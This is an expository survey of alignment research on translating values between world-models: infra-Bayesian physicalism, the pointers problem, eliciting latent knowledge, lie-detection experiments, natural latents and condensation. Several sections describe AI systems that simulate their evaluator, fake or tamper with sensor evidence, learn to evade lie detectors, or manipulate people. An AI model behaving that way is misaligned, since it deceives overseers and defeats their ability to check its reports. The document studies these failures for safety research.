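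A program with two possible outputs shows how the bridge transform works. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the program's output is 1, and with probability 0.2 if its output is 0. The agent has no idea which output is correct. If the lamp behaved the same way for both outputs, nothing physical would depend on the program, and it might not be running at all. Here, the two distributions overlap by 0.2 for "on" and 0.1 for "off", so the probability that the program isn't running can be at most 0.3. Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives the everyday example of computing 7 × 9. For the universe not to run this computation, nobody could ever have entered it into a working calculator, worked it out in their head, or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

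In a comment on the original post, Kosoy says that this approach handles changes of ontology by declaring computations the correct ontology and then using tricks to translate other ontologies into it. To value a cell in the old corridor, for instance, the agent would value certain runs of a program that simulates a four-cell corridor. A robot that worked through its old model in enough detail would run this program itself, and *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* states that it makes no difference whether a computation runs in a computer or in the agent's own mind. So, depending on how the designer wrote the goal, the robot might achieve it by imagining that it had succeeded.

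Under the original theory, an agent can never prefer fewer computations. Kosoy gives the example of an agent that cares only about two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. Having both must be at least as good as having either alone, so the agent can't treat the red room as something to avoid.

This is because the bridge transform can establish that a computation is running but never that it isn't. A closer look at the physical world could always reveal some small feature that depends on the computation. The agent also plans for the worst case. If it hated the red room, its worst case would include experiencing the room whatever it did, so the dislike could never influence its choices.

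A revised bridge transform, which Kosoy devised and Ogren wrote up, removes the restriction. Roughly, it keeps only the possibilities in which as few computations are running as the agent's beliefs allow. Kosoy and Appel mentioned a similar change in 2021 as a "cheap way to escape" the problem, but rejected it because a more precise hypothesis would no longer always lead to more precise beliefs about which computations are running. They expected this to interfere with learning.

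The revised version has this defect, as Ogren acknowledges in a footnote. If an agent knows nothing about how a computation relates to the physical world, the new transform treats that ignorance as evidence and outputs high confidence that the two are unconnected. If the agent then learns only the computation's result, the transform implies that the computation is running. The framework also lacks a learning theory, which Ogren calls its biggest remaining gap, so nobody has yet shown that an agent with these values could reliably learn how to pursue them.

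## How can one agent's valued concepts be found in another agent's world-model?

In de Blanc's corridor, the robot's utility function was a list of numbers that anyone could read, but an AI system that helps a person has no such list. It has its own world-model, can't look inside the person's, and learns about the person's values only from what they say and do. *The Pointers Problem* asks which variables in the world, or in the helper's model, correspond to the latent variables in the person's model, if any do, and what "correspond" means here. The name comes from how these variables seem to the person, to whom "my sister's happiness" feels like something out in the world that the thought points to, rather than a variable in a model.

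### Values that nobody can check

Wentworth imagines the person as a perfect Bayesian agent, so any difficulty in helping them can't come from human irrationality. Even then, a helper may be unable to identify the variables the person values.

Some of an agent's valued concepts, such as the happiness of ghosts or owning a perpetual motion machine, may match nothing in a better world-model.

The person may also never estimate the variable. Wentworth compares a human world-model to a computer program that works out details only on request, which lets the model describe a world much bigger than the brain that holds it. You can value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about them, because you only need to compare your options to choose well. If your utility is f(X₁) + f(X₂) + ... over everyone in the world and your decision affects only person 3, you can compare f(X₃)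 under each option and ignore the rest of the sum. But a powerful helper might affect the stranger in Mumbai, and it would then need the stranger's term, which you never worked out.

Sometimes no evidence will ever settle the matter. Wentworth imagines paying someone to etch our names on a plaque and attach it to a spacecraft leaving the solar system. We would be unhappy if someone took the plaque off at the last minute, but we might never find out.

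The plaque also shows why watching people's choices isn't enough to identify what they value. Suppose the owner gives the plaque's departure a utility of 10 and thinks there is a 90% chance that the launch company will leave it on. Hiring the company then has an expected utility of 9 for her. Another customer cares only about having hired a company with that reputation, and gives this a utility of 9. The two make the same choices. A helper that mistook the owner's values for the other customer's would see nothing wrong with removing the plaque to save weight.

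Wentworth points out that the replacement used in the sealed box of paperclips example works for any utility function over latent variables. If we replace the function with its expected value given the agent's observations and actions, the agent will behave exactly as before.

### Why ranking pictures of worlds doesn't help

A helper could show the person snapshots of possible worlds and ask which they prefer. In Wentworth's example, a genocide is quietly taking place in some of these worlds. The person can't inspect a whole world, so they look at a few pictures and usually don't notice. Suppose that for one such world in twenty, the pictures include a news broadcast showing the mass graves. The person ranks that world low and the other nineteen normally. The rule that best fits these rankings is to keep mass graves out of the news.

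The helper could instead describe its possible actions and ask the person to rank them. This would work if the person could foresee every consequence, but people lack the processing power, and their world-models may be too inaccurate. Some actions may not fit into the person's model at all, as genetic engineering might not have fitted into a premodern thinker's.

If the helper plans with the person's world-model, it will make the person's mistakes. But a better model may not contain the variables that the person's utility function takes as input.

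### Demski's variations

Demski thinks people conflate several problems under this name. One is that nobody can evaluate a whole world, so we have to say what it would mean to evaluate it more carefully than people can. Another is that the helper needs a compact description of its task, such as "cooperate with what this person wants", before it knows what the person wants. A third is that too many utility functions fit the evidence. Demski cites Stuart Armstrong's result that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this, because a utility function with its sign reversed can be just as simple. A helper that takes its goal from a person's values may also manipulate the person if those values are easier to change than to satisfy.

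Demski finds a mismatch of ontologies to be the most prominent problem in Wentworth's post, and illustrates it with depression. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition that causes low mood, poor sleep and so on, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another, with no underlying condition. Suppose an AI models all these links and has no variable for depression, while the people it helps can't follow the details and want depression gone. The AI could convince them that it had cured their depression, but being convinced isn't what they want. It could also adopt their cruder model, but it would then be worse at treating them.

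Wentworth looks for the best translation between the two models. Demski worries that there may be no good translation, in which case the AI shouldn't simply use the least bad one. He would have the AI use whichever model the person believes best tracks what they care about. If they care about depression, for example, they must expect the AI's estimate of depression to be correlated with actual depression. A correlation with the person's own estimate isn't enough, because the AI could achieve that by fooling them.

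You can trust someone else's estimate of a variable in your own model, and people often do. Demski describes a psychiatrist who also has a doctorate in research psychology, sensible views in philosophy, and a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that has led to better treatments. You might well trust this person's judgement of how depressed you are over your own.

### Whose beliefs should the helper use?

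Demski concludes that an AI helping you should use your prior probabilities as well as your utility function. An AI convinced that the moon is made of blue cheese will make plans you have good reason not to trust, even if it has a perfect copy of your utility function. If you do trust the AI's model, you lose nothing by using your prior, because an agent that reasons from your prior will trust that model too.

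For example, suppose an AI's medical model gives a drug a 99% chance of working. You are 90% sure that the model is reliable, and if it isn't, you think the drug has a 50% chance. An agent using your prior would put the chance at 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 94%. If you were only 10% sure that the model is reliable, the agent would put the chance at about 55%.

When Demski first suggested something like this, one reader replied, "I REALLY don't want that". People hold many false or inconsistent beliefs, and a powerful AI that acted on them could do a lot of damage. Demski now says the helper should use the prior people would endorse on reflection, which may be quite different from any we could extract from their brains or behaviour. This answers the objection, but it makes the prior much harder to find, because the helper has to learn which ways of changing one's mind a person considers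 good. People disagree about that too.

Kosoy, reviewing Wentworth's post, agrees that the AI should use the person's prior, but asks how an AI with the same prior and utility function could do better than a person who already acts almost optimally by them. Kosoy answers that the AI has different sensors and different actions available. These can include access to a programmable computer, which in effect lets the AI consider hypotheses that the person couldn't.

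Demski also doubts that a general method for matching models would solve the problem, or that we need one, because the person has preferences about how to handle a mismatch. Wentworth disagrees with the first doubt. He thinks a general method is probably possible if it can report an error when a concept has no counterpart, instead of returning the nearest wrong answer. He expects few errors if most human concepts are ones that any good model would contain, an idea behind his work on natural latents.

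Wentworth accepts that no way of handling the errors is obviously correct, and that the best solution would need the philosophical work Demski has in mind, so the two disagree less than it first seems. A matching method could deal with concepts like trees and cars, and the person's endorsed way of revising their beliefs would matter most for the concepts the method rejected. How useful this approach is depends on how many of the rejected concepts people care about.

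### Can words do the pointing?

A capable AI will presumably know what people mean by "tree" or "happiness", so one commenter proposed finding the corresponding variables in its model by describing our concepts in English. Today's models understand most everyday requests. Another reader gave the example that a model asked to pass the butter passes the butter on the table, not butter further away.

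Wentworth replied with the example of an AI trained to maximise how often someone presses a button. The person promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what the person means and still supply a design with harmful side effects that they won't notice until after pressing the button, because its training rewarded button presses.

The commenter saw this as a separate "motivation problem". After a long conversation with an alien about human happiness, you might both mean the same thing by the word, but the alien may still not care whether anyone is happy. On this view, you can point to happiness but lack a way to make the alien want it. The commenter added that what counts as a good enough pointer would depend on the alien. An English phrase would be enough for an obedient alien, while one that learned by reward would need labelled examples.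 If you could change an alien's values only by brain surgery, you would have to identify the right neurons.

Wentworth answered that all three cases contain the same task, because the phrase, the examples or the neurons must pick out the thing we want and nothing else. An AI may well have a variable for happiness, but we need to know which variable it is before we can build a training signal from it. He agreed that getting an AI to follow a specification is a further problem.

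Part of this dispute is about the word "pointer". The commenter's distinction is worth keeping, since an agent can clearly know what a word refers to without being motivated by it. But the two problems are hard to solve separately when training is the only way to instil the motivation. The training signal usually comes from people's judgements, so the AI may learn to aim at "what people will judge to be happiness" instead of happiness, since it understands both concepts.

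Another commenter doubted that shared words guarantee shared concepts. An AI's concept of a fusion generator might cover only the most efficient ways to get fusion, while ours includes safety requirements. Physicists have also kept words such as "gravity" while changing their theories of what the words describe.

### Two reporters with the same training record

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turns the problem into a question about training. Its example is the SmartVault, a building that uses sensors and machinery to protect a diamond. An AI called the predictor takes a camera feed and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the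 camera. If the predictor can predict what a tampered camera will show, it presumably represents the tampering somewhere.

The designers therefore add a second component, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on easy cases where people are sure of the answer.

Suppose that the predictor and the people each reason with a network of variables, linked by arrows that show which variables depend on which. The people's network has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's network has a variable for what is at each point in space. The reporter might learn to be a direct translator, as the designers want, and search those points for the diamond, then convert the result into the people's terms. Or it might learn to be a human simulator,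 and use only the video and the actions to work out what a person would conclude from them.

| What happens in the vault | What the video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber takes the diamond and fakes the video | The diamond | No | Yes |

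The designers can reliably label the first two rows but not the third, and the two reporters give the same answers wherever the labels are reliable. The reporters therefore have the same training loss, so the data don't favour the honest one. If the people mislabel some cases, the data favour the simulator, which reproduces their mistakes.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. ARC later held a contest for solutions, and its *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to changes in the predictor's internal state, since the human simulator mostly ignores that state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the state as a source of random numbers to choose which situation to describe, from among those a person would consider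 compatible with the video. Its answers vary greatly with the state but don't reveal where the diamond is.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) proves two results about training by feedback. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every agent that is good enough at earning the reward will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that has no preference among capable agents may still produce one that simulates the evaluator. For example, an AI trained to judge whether code is correct might learn to predict which code is correct, or which code an engineer would call correct. The two predictions differ only when the code has bugs that the engineer can't see.

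The title suggests more than the theorems prove. The second theorem shows that an honest agent isn't guaranteed, but leaves open how likely one is. Actual training methods also favor some agents over others that earn the same reward, usually the simpler ones, and the theorem doesn't cover methods that inspect an agent's internal workings. On the other hand, Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers share a single set of variables, so the simulator is a danger even when their ontologies match.

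### What experiments have found

Several research groups have looked for truth inside language models without relying on human labels. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests several of these methods. Some train a probe to find a pattern of internal activity that takes opposite values for a statement and its denial. Others train a probe on easy questions, such as which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that it will work on hard ones.

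In one task, the methods had to pick the correct solution to a maths problem from a pair. When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points. In another task, the methods had to judge whether political statements were true. All but one type of method gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than whether they were true. The methods tend to find whatever distinction is most prominent in the model, which can be what someone in the text believes rather than what is true. Both tests used a small model from 2024, so the numbers may not hold for current models.

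A value peculiar to one person is even harder to find this way. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that does well on several standard tasks without labels. The paper also tests the method on the preferences of an invented person who likes poems that mention the sun, asking the model only which of two poems is better. The method failed, as intended, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem singles out the sun.

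Another approach is to tell the model how good its evaluator is. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) had a model judge whether a user's answer to a simple sum was right. The reward for agreeing with a wrong answer varied, and a label told the model how easily swayed the evaluator was. After training, they gave the model a label it had never seen, for an evaluator that could not be swayed. A model that simulates its evaluator should then simulate an ideal one. It accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. But only six of the nine training runs worked, and the other three kept the original model's habit of agreeing. The test was also fairly easy, because the honest answer already earned the higher reward at the stricter end of the training range. An evaluator that is always wrong about hidden tampering gives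 the model no such examples to extrapolate from.

Lie detection offers more direct evidence about what models represent. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained models to say whether they had just lied. They measured the chance that a detector scores a random lie above a random truthful answer, which is 0.5 for guessing. Training raised this from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie it included, but the detectors reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. They seem to have learned the surface features of each situation. A much larger model scored 0.98 to 0.99 when simply asked, with no extra training. This is encouraging, although the researchers could check every lie in the dataset, so we don't know how the large model would do on lies that people can't detect.

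It is also hard to be sure that a model is lying at all. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, found that models trained to deceive often don't meet this requirement, which makes earlier results, good or bad, hard to interpret. Their post about the study reports limited evidence of the supposedly hidden belief in most of the seven model families they surveyed. They built 13 new models whose hidden beliefs they could verify.

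Models trained to censor certain facts are a more natural test. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) found that asking a censored model to classify its own answer works well as a lie detector. Probes trained on other material also worked, which suggests the models still represent the truth about what they misreport.

The direct translator must also distinguish what is true from what people believe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports some evidence that models represent the two separately. One probe separates falsehoods that people in a past era believed from falsehoods they didn't, and the pattern it picks up is almost unrelated to the one a truth probe picks up. But the truth probe may partly measure how plausible or coherent a statement sounds. Using such detectors in training is also risky. Cundy and Gleave (2025)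 found in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that a model may become honest or may learn to get past the detector.

These experiments mostly concern things the model and the researchers both have words for, such as sums, chess moves and historical facts. They test whether a model reports what it represents, which is an easier problem than Demski's case of an AI with no variable for depression. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a predictor that keeps factual statements separate from statements about what a person would say, so that people can ask it about its latent variables directly. The paper acknowledges that such a system could still hold beliefs in a form it can't express as statements, and that questions would not reveal them.

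## Which concepts are guaranteed to translate between world-models?

Wentworth's hope for a general way to match concepts depends on which concepts any good world-model must contain. In *Natural Latents*, he and David Lorell prove a theorem about this for two agents, Alice and Bob, whose world-models make the same predictions about some observables but may explain them with completely different latent variables. Alice wants to be sure that anyone who knew the values of Bob's latents could work out the value of hers. She can't see Bob's model, so the guarantee has to hold for every model he might have.

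### Mediation and redundancy

The guarantee depends on two properties of a latent variable. Suppose the room from the earlier example, which is warm half the time, has thermometers on both its left and right walls. Each thermometer is still correct 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Let X₁ be the readings on the left wall and X₂ the readings on the right wall.

A latent variable mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once we know its value. The left wall's readings are evidence about the right wall's only because both depend on the room's condition. Someone who already knows that the room is warm can't predict the right wall's readings any better by looking at the left wall's, so the room's condition mediates between them.

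A variable is redundant if we could work out its value from either X₁ or X₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bike in a photograph, which any small patch of the bike would reveal. They measure departures from mediation and redundancy in bits. The mediation error is the information X₁ still gives about X₂ once we know the variable. The redundancy errors are the variable's conditional entropies given X₁ and given X₂.

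A natural latent mediates and is also redundant. Whether the room's condition qualifies depends on how many thermometers there are.

| Thermometers on each wall | Redundancy error (uncertainty about the room after reading one wall) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 bits |
| 3 | 0.14 bits |
| 10 | 0.003 bits |

With one thermometer on each wall, the room's condition explains why the readings agree, but it can't be determined from either reading alone. The condition is very nearly a natural latent when each wall has ten thermometers.

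Some pairs of observables have no natural latent. For an exact one to exist, each observable must determine some shared quantity, and the two must be independent given that quantity. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets these conditions. Wentworth and Lorell also expect natural latents in systems where part of the state almost never changes while the rest is quickly scrambled. The lasting part is then a natural latent between the system now and the system later.

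How we group the observables affects the size of the errors. The bias of a die is a poor natural latent over 1,000 separate rolls, partly because the error bound grows with the number of observables. The bias is a much better natural latent over two batches of 500 rolls.

### Why the translation works

The main theorem is that a mediator determines every redundant variable. Suppose Bob's latent Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Alice's latent Λ′ is redundant, meaning it can be computed from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. Then Λ′ is a function of Λ.

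Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Both also equal Λ′, so they always equal each other. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. Two independent fair coins, for example, disagree half the time. So for each value of Bob's latent Λ, Alice's latent Λ′ has just one value.

When the conditions hold only approximately, the argument becomes a bound on how uncertain we remain about Alice's latent once we know Bob's:

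H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ mediation error of Λ + redundancy error of Λ′ given X₁ + redundancy error of Λ′ given X₂.

To see why, suppose we know Λ and then observe X₂. The remaining uncertainty about Λ′ is at most the redundancy error for X₂. The uncertainty that X₂ removed is at most the information X₂ gives about X₁ and Λ′ together. This information has two parts. The part about X₁ is at most the mediation error. The part about Λ′ once X₁ is also known is at most the uncertainty about Λ′ that X₁ leaves, which is bounded by the other redundancy error. Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a shorter algebraic proof.

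If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so any mediator Bob uses will determine it. This gives her the guarantee she wanted.

Wentworth and Lorell also show that no other latent comes with this guarantee. They assume that Alice's latent mediates, since a good model should explain why its observables are related. Suppose that every mediator Bob could choose determines Alice's latent. Bob could choose X₁ as his latent, which mediates trivially because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. X₁ must therefore determine Alice's latent, and by the same argument so must X₂. Alice's latent is therefore redundant, and since it also mediates, it is natural.

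In the room with one thermometer per wall, Bob's only latent could be the left-hand reading. He predicts the right-hand reading from it exactly as well as Alice does, but it is wrong about the room 10% of the time. No translation could fix this, because his model doesn't contain the missing information.

If Alice and Bob both use natural latents over the same observables, each one's latent determines the other's, so their concepts differ only in their labels.

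### A thousand coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example in which the conditions hold only approximately. Carol has a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median (the side that came up more often), then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The coin's bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the first batch determines it completely and the second almost always has the same median. Someone who has seen only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median.

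A rough calculation gives a similar number. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the second batch leaves real doubt about the first batch's median only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. This happens about 6% of the time, and the median is then almost equally likely to take either value, which is about 1 bit of uncertainty. The average uncertainty is therefore about 0.06 bits.

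Wentworth and Lorell's version of the theorem counts the larger redundancy error twice, so the bias should determine the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. They leave proving the tighter bound of 0.058 bits as an exercise. It follows from the bound above because the redundancy error given the first batch is zero.

The median isn't a natural latent, because it doesn't explain everything the batches have in common. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, which we couldn't tell from knowing only that most flips were heads. But we can still recover the median from any model that explains how the batches are related. So a redundant concept that an agent values can be translated even if it isn't a natural latent. When a natural latent exists, it determines every redundant variable, so it is the most detailed concept that the theorem can guarantee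 will translate.

### Rewriting a utility function

Suppose Alice's utility depends only on a natural latent Λ′, so that U = u(Λ′). To restate it in Bob's model, we can define g(Λ) as the most probable value of Λ′ given Bob's latent Λ, and use u(g(Λ)) as the new utility. Unlike de Blanc's method, this doesn't require the two models to have similar structures.

How often will g be wrong? *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether a low conditional entropy implies that some function gives the right value with high probability. It does, because the best guess is wrong with probability at most

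½ · H(Λ′ | Λ), measured in bits.

To see this for a yes-or-no variable, let p be the probability of the less likely answer, which is also the chance that the best guess is wrong. The entropy is 0 when p is 0 and 1 bit when p is ½. In between, its graph lies above the straight line joining those two points, so the entropy is at least 2p.

The result also holds for variables with more than two values. If the most likely value has probability m of at least ½, we can merge all the others into one, which cannot raise the entropy, and apply the same argument. If m is below ½, the entropy is at least log₂(1/m), which is greater than 2(1 − m). Averaging over the values of Λ gives the general bound.

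In Carol's case, 0.12 bits means that someone who knows the coin's bias will guess the median wrongly at most 6% of the time, and the tighter figure of 0.058 bits lowers this to about 3%. If they always guess the side the coin favours, they are actually wrong about 1.3% of the time. If an agent's utilities for the median range from 0 to 100, the looser bound means the rewritten function is off by at most 6 points on average.

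That average is over the probability distribution Alice and Bob agreed on, but an agent that maximises the rewritten utility will change the distribution. Suppose there are ten thermometers on each wall and Bob's latent is the left wall's readings, which the theorem allows. Those readings are wrong about the room less than 0.2% of the time, so the translation looks excellent. But an agent that maximises the rewritten utility can hold a hairdryer to the left wall and leave the room cold. The two walls' readings then differ, so the room's condition is no longer redundant across them.

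The bound can't prevent this, because an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand under the agreed distribution may be certain under some plan. We could rely on the translation only if agreement, mediation and redundancy held under the distribution each plan would produce. Rubenstein and colleagues place a similar requirement on coarse causal models, which have to give the right results for every allowed intervention.

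### Latents that no observation pins down

Many useful latents aren't redundant in this strict sense. After 1,000 flips, Carol still doesn't know most of the decimal places of her coin's bias. But another 1,000 flips would narrow the likely range only by a factor of about 1.4.

Wentworth and Lorell therefore distinguish two kinds of natural latent. Either observable alone determines a deterministic natural latent, at least approximately. A stochastic natural latent can remain uncertain after we know one observable, but the other must then add almost no information about it. A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gives the example of a temperature that affects whether a mirror fogs up and whether you have goose pimples. After seeing the mirror, you still don't know the temperature, but looking at your skin adds almost no information about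 it.

The example also suggests how to find a deterministic latent. We could replace the temperature with a variable that records only whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs up. Another reader points out that this works only if goose pimples depend on roughly the same range.

When the conditions hold exactly, a stochastic natural latent is always a deterministic one with random noise added, and we can remove the noise. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that something similar is true when the conditions hold approximately. This would be useful because the translation theorem needs deterministic latents, but stochastic ones are easier to look for in data. We can look for stochastic latents by searching for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two.

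*$500 Bounty Problem* offered a reward for a proof in April 2025. A commenter suggested keeping the first binary digit of a coin's bias and discarding the later ones, which are mostly noise. A proof would have to do the equivalent for every possible latent.

Wentworth and Lorell posted their own proof that August. They first replaced the latent with a new one, drawn at random using only one of the observables. The other observable then adds no further information about the new latent, so one of the redundancy conditions holds exactly. According to *Resampling Conserves Redundancy Approximately*, this would increase the error in the other condition at most ninefold. They then looked for a latent that couldn't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another, and merged the values of this latent that made the same predictions.

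Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that the resampling step was invalid, and Wentworth and Lorell couldn't repair it. In January 2026, *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* examined simple candidates for the deterministic latent. Suppose two yes-or-no observables match 90% of the time. A constant latent is perfectly redundant but leaves 0.53 bits of shared information unexplained. A latent that copies one observable explains all the shared information, but seeing only the other observable leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the latent.

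In August 2026, after about a month of work with AI models, Lorell obtained a proof, verified in Lean, that bounds the total error of deterministic latents. A latent's total error is the sum of its mediation error and its two redundancy errors. For any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Others soon lowered the constant to 698 and then to 96, also with the help of AI. It can't be lower than about 1.95, and Lorell's numerical tests suggest that the smallest constant that works is close to 2. A version for more than two observables has a constant that depends on how many there are.

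The size of the constant matters in practice. To guarantee a deterministic latent with a total error below 0.1 bits, we would need a stochastic latent with a total error below about 0.00006 bits if the constant is 1,771, about 0.001 bits if it is 96, or 0.05 bits if it is 2.

The conjecture is false if we strengthen it to say that some deterministic latent explains the shared information at least as well as the stochastic one, with redundancy errors at most a fixed multiple as large. One counterexample uses the two observables that match 90% of the time and a stochastic latent that copies the first observable with probability 1% and is otherwise blank. This latent leaves 0.526 bits of shared information unexplained and has a redundancy error of only 0.0047 bits. A constant latent leaves 0.531 bits unexplained, which is slightly too much to qualify, and every other deterministic latent has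 redundancy errors of at least 0.469 bits, about 100 times the stochastic latent's. We can make this ratio as large as we like by having the stochastic latent copy the observable less often. This example doesn't refute the total-error version, because the constant latent's total error of 0.531 bits is almost the same as the stochastic latent's.

### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that explains what a group of observables have in common. A world-model has many latents, some of which concern only a few observables. In his theory of condensation (2025), Sam Eisenstat studies when two agents will organise all their latents in corresponding ways.

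Demski's review, *Condensation*, explains the theory by analogy with an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The aim is to minimise how much text the clerk fetches. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so it makes sense to put the equations in a separate notebook with the tags of both. The clerk then doesn't fetch the same material twice for a visitor who asks about both subjects.

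In the probabilistic version, the questions become observables, or any other variables we want to know about, and the notebooks become latents. A latent's scope, as I use the term, is the set of observables it informs. Each observable must be recoverable from the latents whose scopes include it.

*Elementary Condensation* (2026), by Jan Kirchner, gives an example with three words. A fair coin decides whether the topic is animals or tools. Each word is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools, again with equal probability. The three words carry four bits of information, one for the topic and one for each word's identity within the topic. The table compares three ways of storing these bits.

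| Question | Fewest bits possible | Each word stored separately | Topic stored once, for all three words | Topic stored for words 2 and 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is word 1? | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| What are words 1 and 2? | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| What are words 2 and 3? | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| What are all three words? | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the arrangement that gives the topic its correct scope achieves the minimum for every question. The minimum is the joint entropy of the question's variables. Harwood (2026), in an explainer also titled *Condensation*, relates this to data compression, where entropy limits how short a code can be on average.

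Eisenstat's conditioned score formalises the cost of a question. One latent is above another if its scope contains the other's scope and more. For a question about a set A of observables,

score(A) = Σ H(latent | all latents above it),

where the sum is over latents whose scopes overlap A. The score conditions on the latents above because the clerk always fetches those as well. For example, if we store the topic for all three words and also store word 1 in full, the full word has an entropy of 2 bits but adds only 1 bit once we know the topic. If the score equals the joint entropy for every possible question, the condensation is perfect.

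### Agreement on a concept and its context

In any two perfect condensations of the same observables, a latent in one model and the latent with the same scope in the other carry exactly the same information when each is taken together with everything above it in its own model.

The latents above are needed because the two individual latents may be statistically independent. Suppose Alice and Bob both store the topic for all three words. For each word, Alice also stores 0 for "cat" or "hammer" and 1 for "dog" or "saw". Bob stores 0 for "cat" or "saw" and 1 for "dog" or "hammer". Both arrangements are perfect, but if we know only that Bob's digit is 0, Alice's is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Once we also know the topic, each digit determines the other. We could therefore restate an agent's utility function over Alice's digit in Bob's model, but the new function would need both his digit and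 the topic.

Natural latents are a special case. If Λ is a natural latent over several observables, we can assign it a scope that includes all of them, store each observable in full under its own scope, and leave every other scope empty. The score for a question about A is then H(Λ) plus the entropy of each observable in A given Λ. Because Λ mediates between the observables, this sum is the joint entropy of Λ and the observables in A. Because Λ is redundant, those observables determine it, so the score equals their joint entropy, which is the minimum. If Alice and Bob each start from a natural latent, nothing is stored at a broader scope than either latent, so each determines the other by the agreement theorem.

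Conversely, we can start from a perfect condensation and collect all the latents that inform more than one member of a group of observables. Together, these latents mediate between the members, but we may need all the observables except one to recover them. We get an ordinary natural latent if the group has no further structure shared by only some of its members.

Perfect condensation requires that each latent be recoverable from any one of the observables in its scope. Demski notes that even approximately perfect condensation is sometimes impossible. Consider a lamp that is on when exactly one of two switches is up, where each switch is up half the time. Any two of the three variables are independent, so no pair has shared information to store. But if we store all three separately, answering a question about all of them takes 3 bits, when 2 would be enough.

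### When one concept matches several

Eisenstat has since relaxed the conditions. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), an almost perfect condensation has a limited number of latents, and each need only be recoverable from a sufficiently large share of the observables it informs, given the latents above it. In one example, the latents are the unknown biases of dice, and each observation is the sum of two dice. A single total gives little information about either die's bias, but many totals involving the same die reveal its bias. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* finds that a low conditioned score is a stronger requirement than these conditions.

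If the scopes of the latents also differ enough from one another, the latents of two such models match one to one. Without that condition, a small set of latents in one model determines each latent in the other. Eisenstat sketches these results without full proofs and would like less artificial examples.

A random walk shows why one-to-one matching can fail. At each step, a walker moves up or down by one with equal probability, and the observables are the walker's positions over time. A model can organise these by recording a position near the middle of the walk as a latent, then positions near the middle of each half, and so on. Given any recorded position, the parts of the walk before and after it are independent. This holds wherever the walk is cut, so two models can cut it at different points and have latents that don't match one-to-one.

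Suppose Alice makes her first cut at step 500 of 1,000 and Bob makes his at step 480. Given Bob's first latent, Alice's is still uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. If one of Bob's later cuts is at step 510, also knowing the position at that step reduces the standard deviation to about 2.6, and closer cuts would reduce it further. So Alice's one latent corresponds to a few of Bob's, at slightly different levels of detail. If Alice cares about being high up at step 500, her utility function has to become a function of several of Bob's variables.

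Eisenstat expects similar trouble in ordinary scenes. One latent might describe the position of a tree, and others might describe its branches. If the tree is much bigger than each branch, we can recover its overall shape without looking at any one branch. When the sizes are closer, it is harder to say which information belongs to the tree and which to the branch.

### What the guarantees assume

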